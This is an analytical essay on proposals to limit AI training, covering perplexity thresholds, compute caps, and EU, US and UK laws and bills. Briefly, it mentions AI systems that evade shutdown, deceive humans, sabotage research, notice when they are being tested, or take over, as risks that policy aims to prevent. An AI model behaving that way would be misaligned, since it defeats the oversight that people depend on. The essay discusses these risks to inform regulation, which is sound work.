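log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token, given the text before it)

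Suppose a model gives three actual tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77. The perplexity, for which lower is better, is e^0.77, or about 2.2. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki gave figures for OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's internal code. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

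| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot predict |

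Perplexity has an advantage for a rule about training. Pretraining works by reducing almost exactly this number, so a developer can monitor it throughout a run and stop before the model crosses a limit. Developers can also often forecast it from runs that use far less computing power, which nobody can do for skill at pathogen design. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final score on internal code from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

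### Whether perplexity tracks dangerous ability

Perplexity tracks only part of what makes a model dangerous. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress between them came from later training and models that reason before they answer. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of the improvement up to late 2025.

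The measure also doesn't distinguish one subject from another. Two models could have the same score on OpenAI's code even if all the hazardous virology had been filtered out of one model's training data. Their scores would give a regulator no reason to treat them differently. A limit on the base model also would not have covered OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous after pretraining by training it on biological threats.

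An agreed limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where danger starts. Even where scores and abilities have improved together, the scores may not predict what the next model can do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but questions how much of it reflects everything improving over time. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels.

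The scores may also become harder to interpret. No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so the spacing between limits would have to shrink by an unknown amount.

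Companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft made one direct comparison because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft suggests that other companies could report the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they split it. They would still need a shared test set that nobody had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

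Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is an especially odd basis for a limit relative to people. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it could barely write a working program. OpenAI would need the other evaluations to set a meaningful limit relative to people.

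Perplexity could still work well as a tripwire. If a new model scores far below its predecessors, developers have good reason to stop and test it for previously unseen abilities. Pachocki expects models around the next range to be harder to audit and more aware of when they are being tested, which is a reason to require better monitoring first. But a score above the limit would not show that a model was safe.

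### Prohibiting superintelligence, or very large training runs

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

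OpenAI's announcement is similar in places. The company would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control by building it. But its proposal would let companies continue until they reached a limit, then go past it once they had shown adequate safeguards. Under the Statement, the public would also have to agree, even if the developers were satisfied with their safeguards. The Statement is closer to a training ban than OpenAI's proposal, though it allows the restriction to be lifted and covers general capability instead of a named skill.

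The Statement is short and includes no method for applying the prohibition. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can confirm that a model meets this description until the model exists, and by then the prohibition has failed. A system that is superhuman at AI research but mediocre at writing novels also might not count. An enforceable version would need a proxy that officials can measure before such a model exists.

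The most common proposal for limiting overall capability is to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a ceiling that would apply to everyone and fall as training methods improved. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10²⁷ operations (basic arithmetic steps) per training run. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later that year would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about a fiftieth of Aguirre's cap and about 20 times the treaty's limit.

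Researchers estimate the number of operations needed for pretraining by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies and inspectors can therefore apply the rule without judging what the model can do. A company can calculate before a run starts whether it would break the rule, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran.

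A fixed ceiling on training compute still allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁷. Automated AI research could speed this up. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to computing power alone as the measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which makes it far more intrusive than a limit on large runs.

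### Too weak

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI progress could become very rapid very soon and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A 60-day wait between generations would not achieve that. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that developers will build superintelligence in 2027, and writes that he has seen no plan that could make a good outcome likely if they do.

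The waits also look short compared with what companies say about testing. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished, and OpenAI's staff found some failures in its long-horizon model only by using it. Two weeks is enough to run standard evaluations but probably not to discover a subtle tendency to sabotage research.

Amodei replies that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. His proposed law would also include testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a release. That power matters more than the length of the delay, because if the delay always ends on schedule, testers have time to find a problem but no way to act on it. Letting an agency extend the delay for as long as the problem lasted would partly solve this.

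The critics also disagree with Amodei about whether to pause at all. Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. Only some of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause depend on other countries continuing development. If he would reject even a universal pause, better international enforcement wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Too favourable to incumbents

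Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier developers lets companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei has no plan to ensure that the officials who control the rules act well. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which had just raised about $81 billion on the stock market, can easily pay for outside testing and long waits, while a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

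The law would apply only at or near the frontier, so a small company far behind would pay nothing. The waiting period could even favour challengers. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a leader's advantage. If a model counts as frontier only when it beats every existing model, the company in second place could use its new model immediately. Cost is a stronger objection to the testing requirements than to the wait.

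Critics also question the timing. Amodei published his proposal 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the company's prospectus says that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Such doubts are a good reason to distrust a voluntary wait, but they have little bearing on a legal one, which would bind Anthropic whatever its motives.

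### Enforcement at home and abroad

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company follows its 14-day rule. Amodei has not promised to log which jobs use the new model or to publish the log. An evaluator inside the company could probably check this by comparing the date training ended with the records of every job that ran the model, much as someone can check whether a grader saw a chain of thought. Deciding whether an exempt job was really safety work would take more judgment. Mowshowitz warns that companies have so far given embedded evaluators less access than promised.

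A harder problem is that an American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. In the simple loop, a company with a 90-day wait completes three generations while an unrestricted rival completes 12, so a lead of that size could disappear within a year. A country that followed the rule alone would therefore fall behind fastest during rapid self-improvement, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

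Neither government has shown much interest in a joint slowdown. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the American export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions even without an agreement. His view is more convincing while people still do most AI research than it would be once a rival could do that research without them.

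The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard it would be to control self-improving AI. In June, Anthropic suggested loosely modelling controls on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and acknowledged that the leading developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is designing its successor looks from outside much like one where a model is answering customers' questions. To verify a waiting period, inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing. To verify a limit on perplexity, they would need access to the model. A compute ceiling would require the least access, since inspectors can estimate a facility's capacity from its chips and power supply, though they would still have to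 establish how much of that capacity went into a single run.

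## What existing and proposed laws forbid

Existing laws mostly do not restrict training. They forbid companies from selling or using certain AI systems, or require them to disclose how they manage the risks of large models. The closest to a training ban is a British criminal offence covering tools that generate images of child abuse. A bill before the US Congress would restrict training much more.

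| Law, bill or policy | Forbidden act | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Selling, putting into service or using listed kinds of system | None before the system reaches the market or enters service |
| EU ban on AI-generated sexual imagery, from 2 December 2026 | The same acts, for systems that produce child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None directly |
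| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Failing to document a model, or to assess and reduce its risks | The code of practice allows development to continue only at acceptable risk |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | Covers training a model for that purpose |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Failing to publish and follow a safety framework, or to report incidents | Only what the developer's own framework restricts |
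| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Starting to train without safeguards, or using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Conditions before training |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | Developing, deploying, possessing or funding superintelligence or systems with listed dangerous traits | A ban, plus a pause for other advanced models |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (proposed) | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | A ban |
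| US policy on dangerous biology, July 2026 | Spending federal money on certain experiments | Exempts most purely computational work |

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that have been illegal in the European Union since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour, manipulating them in ways that cause significant harm, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. For most of these practices, the Act forbids placing the AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

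The EU AI Act does not forbid training the AI systems it prohibits companies from selling or using. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company could train software to read office workers' emotions and would break the Act only when it sold or used the software. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not mention pathogens, exploits or automated AI research.

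The EU AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model and publish a summary of the training data, though open models are exempt from some of these duties. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can begin before training ends.

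The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must fix the problem before proceeding, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

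This is a development halt, and probably the strongest rule about training that the largest developers have accepted under any law. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the measures the code spells out cover market access and safeguards, not stopping a training run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

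It's also unclear how far the rule applies to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own research. The Act requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from development, and the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main pretraining run. But the Article 2 exemption covers development before a model reaches the market, and an internal model may never reach it.

### Sexual imagery

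In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. Under the political agreement that the Parliament announced in May, they cover systems designed to produce such images and systems that providers sell without reasonable measures to prevent such output.

Like the rest of Article 5, these bans cover sale and use, and the exemption for earlier development still applies. They may influence training indirectly, because a provider could remove explicit images from its training data as one of its reasonable measures. It could also keep the data unchanged and block the images at output.

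The British offence does cover training. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so it should cover a file of model weights. Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model on abuse images for this purpose commits the offence by making the tool, even if they never release it, and good security and a reliable refusal filter would not be a defence.

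The offence is still narrow, because it depends on the purpose for which a tool was made or adapted. A general image model may be able to combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Its developer probably commits no offence under this provision, because they did not make or adapt the model to do that. Lawmakers could draft a ban this strict because almost nobody has a legitimate use for the forbidden tool.

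A developer or charity that tested whether a model could produce abuse images risked committing a crime if the model produced one. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under safeguards. Any ban on training for pathogen design would need a similar exemption.

Older criminal laws against possessing abuse images also restrict training data, since a developer can't lawfully keep the images in a data set. These laws haven't kept the material out entirely when companies collected data from the web faster than anyone could inspect it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images among those linked in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image links that developers had used to train image generators.

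### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

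SB 53 doesn't limit the capabilities a model may have. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if it promises there to halt training at a certain threshold, breaking that promise could break the law. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

This gives companies a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the document they write for the state. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz cites this as evidence that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A more charitable explanation is that having a separate document lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it misses one.

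OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework likewise omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development. If California treats only this compliance document as the legal framework, the attorney general could not use SB 53 to enforce that instruction directly.

New York came closer to a substantive prohibition. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths, but would still have let them finish training it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

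Illinois's SB 315 also builds on developers' published frameworks and adds independent audits. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, which outsiders usually can't. But a company that follows its rules may continue training if those rules allow it.

### The conditions before training in SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

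The bill allowed a developer that met these conditions to train a model with any capability. Its main prohibition was on releasing a trained model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

An early, stricter draft would have barred developers from starting to train certain models if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Companies would have had to predict a model's capabilities before training it, which they still can't do reliably. The legislature dropped the provision before passing the bill.

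Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His point about size is a good objection to any rule based only on training compute. The small protein models in the filtering experiments would have fallen far below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept that threshold but dropped the conditions that developers had to meet before training.

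### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development.

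Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their original summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include any system capable enough to disempower humanity.

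Current models already match people on a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording could have banned many existing products. The clause about easy modification would have made the ban easier to enforce, though, because a developer could not have escaped it by releasing a model that needed only a little fine-tuning to fall under it.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, also lists evasion of shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. It reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, possessing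 or funding a system with these traits.

On that account, the bill includes training bans for several named capabilities, and it seems to use a result test. The ban on possession goes further, since a developer that discovered such a capability after training could not keep the weights, even in secure storage.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The press release supports this reading by describing existing models that hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Deception is an even easier trait to meet, because almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie. Without a minimum level for each trait, the ban could cover most current frontier models. The sponsors may want that for the most dangerous models, but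 Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

Casar has described the bill's target in different ways. In the press release, he says the bill would halt dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biochemical weapons. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which would not cover training if it banned only use.

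#### The pause and the penalties

The temporary pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. GPT-4's training probably exceeded that threshold. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

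A strict ban on modification could also prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a newly discovered flaw. The department would need an exemption for repairs or another way to make the model safe in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

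After the pause, developers would submit plans before developing a model and would need approval before deploying it. The department would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This implies that a company might sometimes be able to keep a model that broke the ban if it removed the forbidden capability. The department would then need to decide whether unlearning had removed the capability well enough, since fine-tuning can easily reverse it.

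Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and HK01 reports that employees without decision-making power could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their right to operate and forfeit assets. These penalties are heavy for a rule whose limit depends on test results, because a researcher could hardly be expected to know whether a model exceeds that limit if the developer's own evaluations are inconclusive. However, the recklessness requirement should protect people who took reasonable care.

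*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their own commitments. It quotes OpenAI's and Meta's promises to halt development and Anthropic's 2023 pledge. The bill's proposed pause resembles these commitments, except that a government department would set the conditions for ending it. The bill also includes a permanent ban, which goes further than any of the commitments.

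#### Support and prospects

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach. In a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported in September, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal. The poll preceded the full bill, so it is a better measure of support for the general idea than for the list of traits or the prison terms.

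Both versions were still in committee in November. The Democrats won control of both chambers in that month's elections, HK01 reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari urged them to take up the ban and the pause on their first day. The current bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto them. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

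### Other bills in Washington and London

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would prohibit companies and others from deploying an advanced AI system commercially without taking part in a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day. The tests would include attempts to bypass safeguards, and officials would also develop options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation. The bill would not ban training, but it could produce evidence for such a ban, since its text, published by the U.S. Congress, describes the purpose as giving lawmakers empirical data for later regulation.

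In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and would monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to building superintelligence. A regulator could therefore, in principle, restrict an input such as computing power before anyone had trained a model. In the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, precursors are traits of the AI system itself.

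Sobel's private member's bill defines superintelligence by its capability to neutralise, displace or subvert the human authorities responsible for national security. This definition avoids comparing a model with people on every mental task. But an inspector can't safely test whether a model could defeat the government, so enforcement would depend on simulations and on how officials defined the precursors to superintelligence. Few private members' bills become law without the government's support.

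### The gain-of-function pause of 2014–2017

Biology has a precedent for restricting research because of what it might create. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, sometimes to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a laboratory accident, or someone copying the method, could start a pandemic. Several safety lapses at American government laboratories in 2014 added to the fear of an accident.

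In October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory route. The pause didn't cover ordinary work on natural strains unless the same result was likely. The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily, but it did not make the experiments illegal.

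Even this narrow pause needed exceptions. The National Institutes of Health initially halted 21 projects and later allowed ten of them to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice, which fitted the description of dangerous research, but they were doing it to test treatments.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for research expected to create enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and consider whether safer methods could answer the same question. In the terms used for AI, the pause was a development halt.

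The episode shows that a government can define a risky line of research narrowly enough to stop it without shutting down the whole field. It is weaker evidence that such a rule prevents the capability from appearing, since private and foreign laboratories could continue the work. The pause also depended on scientists predicting the results of their own experiments, and an AI developer would find it just as hard to predict whether a training run will produce a banned capability.

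### The White House policy of July 2026

The Trump administration's policy of July 2026 comes closer to a ban, though it works through funding, as the earlier pause did. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for certain research abroad. The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

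The policy treats computational work differently. If a team uses a computer model to design a pathogen and then proposes to create it, the policy applies to the proposal. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if the researchers develop models or use them to design new biological agents. A federally funded group may therefore train a model to design a more transmissible virus, as long as nobody on the project plans to make the virus.

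This exemption is sensible because a design on a computer can't infect a technician, and the same models help scientists develop vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. It makes less sense if the concern is deliberate misuse, because the model might be what an attacker lacks. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, a different group can use them to produce the design and do the laboratory work without federal money.

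The White House will convene an interagency group to monitor biological research that uses AI, but this doesn't restrict what anyone may train. In an open letter the month before, Altman, Amodei and others asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for orders of synthetic DNA. Such a law would give authorities a chance to stop an attacker who has a design before they obtain the DNA, but it wouldn't prevent a model from producing the design.

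## The argument for explicit bans, premise by premise

Supporters of a training ban want no model to be able to design a more dangerous pathogen in the first place. In its strongest form, their argument makes five claims about a capability:

1. It does far more harm than good.
2. Once a developer has trained it into a model, nobody can reliably contain it.
3. Lawmakers can name it in advance, and developers can separate it from abilities that people want.
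4. Inspectors can detect a breach.
5. A ban lowers the risk even if other developers carry on.

Few people defend all five premises. Many of the people cited below want other measures, such as a cap on computing power or tests before release, and might well oppose a ban based on their arguments.

### Far more harm than good

Amodei comes close to accepting this claim for biological weapons. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make such weapons. That ban would cover use, so a company could still train the capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, goes further. It would require independent testing before anyone uses powerful systems and ban the most dangerous ones outright.

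There is some evidence that people attempt the harmful uses. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic has blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. But "could support" is a loose description, and some of those users may have been doing ordinary research.

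*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, argues for concentrating on the small set of biological capabilities that could help someone create a pandemic, because a transmissible pathogen, unlike a toxin, can keep spreading beyond the people it first reaches.

Even these capabilities can have medical uses. Pannu and colleagues considered only one example on their list, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and validated. Gene therapists want something similar, because they carry genes into cells with modified viruses, which patients' immune systems attack. A supporter of a ban can reply that it should cover only viruses that could cause a pandemic. That is a good reply, but the ban then depends more on whether a developer can teach a model one application of a skill without the other.

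The claim fails for software exploitation because this capability clearly does a lot of good by finding flaws for defenders. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that defenders now struggle to patch flaws quickly enough. Until they catch up, finding more flaws may help them less than it helps attackers, who need only one unpatched flaw.

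### Containing a trained capability

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest argument that containment will fail. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the trained model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save it repeatedly. A developer that regrets training a model can delete every copy it knows about but has no accepted way to prove that none remain. Barnett concludes that not training a catastrophically dangerous model would be far less burdensome than containing one.

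Proving to a rival government that a model has been deleted is much harder than keeping the model secure. A company might protect its weights for years without being able to prove that it has done so. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill takes the same approach: a company could still train a dangerous model, but the government could block its release. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could do this if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

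The best reply is that a small yearly risk adds up. If, for illustration, safeguards had a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A rule that applies only when a risk is imminent is poorly suited to a danger that accumulates this way. The accounts Anthropic blocked also don't show how many it missed.

Barnett's argument covers a lot, though, because he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to help develop a directly harmful system. Read broadly, this definition might include open coding models that people have already downloaded. The argument is most convincing when one leak could cause a disaster and no public model already offers the same help.

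### Naming and separating it

Pannu and colleagues think biologists have useful experience in naming dangerous capabilities. For example, they would test whether a model can help make a pathogen more transmissible, instead of checking it against a list of pathogens. Lists are easy to follow but miss new threats, and engineers increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another. They want "a scalpel rather than an ax", but they propose evaluating models before deployment, not a training ban.

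The capabilities to ban are harder to name when the concern is loss of control. *The Future of Life Institute proposal for President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) calls for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, including those capable of self-improvement and self-replication. Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". His wording states a clear political aim but doesn't specify anything a developer could measure during training.

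Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that anyone can draw these lines yet. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers. They fear that official approval would become "safety-washing".

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would prefer to restrict dangerous development directly, but they use a limit on pretraining compute as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough.

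A ban can avoid some of this guesswork, since a developer knows which tasks it rewards and can test saved copies of the model for capabilities it didn't directly reward. These checks help detect a banned capability, but they don't help a developer build a good model without it. The filtering experiments suggest that building such a model is more feasible when the ban covers pathogens than when it covers exploits.

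### Detecting a breach

If a company with 10,000 AI chips secretly trained a model to enhance viruses, an inspector could examine its data records, training logs, use of computing power and finished models, but each check would miss something different.

#### Data records

Records of the training data would show whether the company used virology papers, experimental results or exercises in modifying a virus. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that makes such records harder to falsify. An engineer submits a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the training and signs a record of the inputs and outputs. The record includes hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, so a verifier can later check whether a dataset or model matches the record.

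The prototype handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images, so it is far from being able to handle the training of a frontier language model. A fingerprint also identifies a file but does not show whether its contents are dangerous. An inspector would still have to examine the data, and might miss harmless-looking documents that together teach a dangerous skill.

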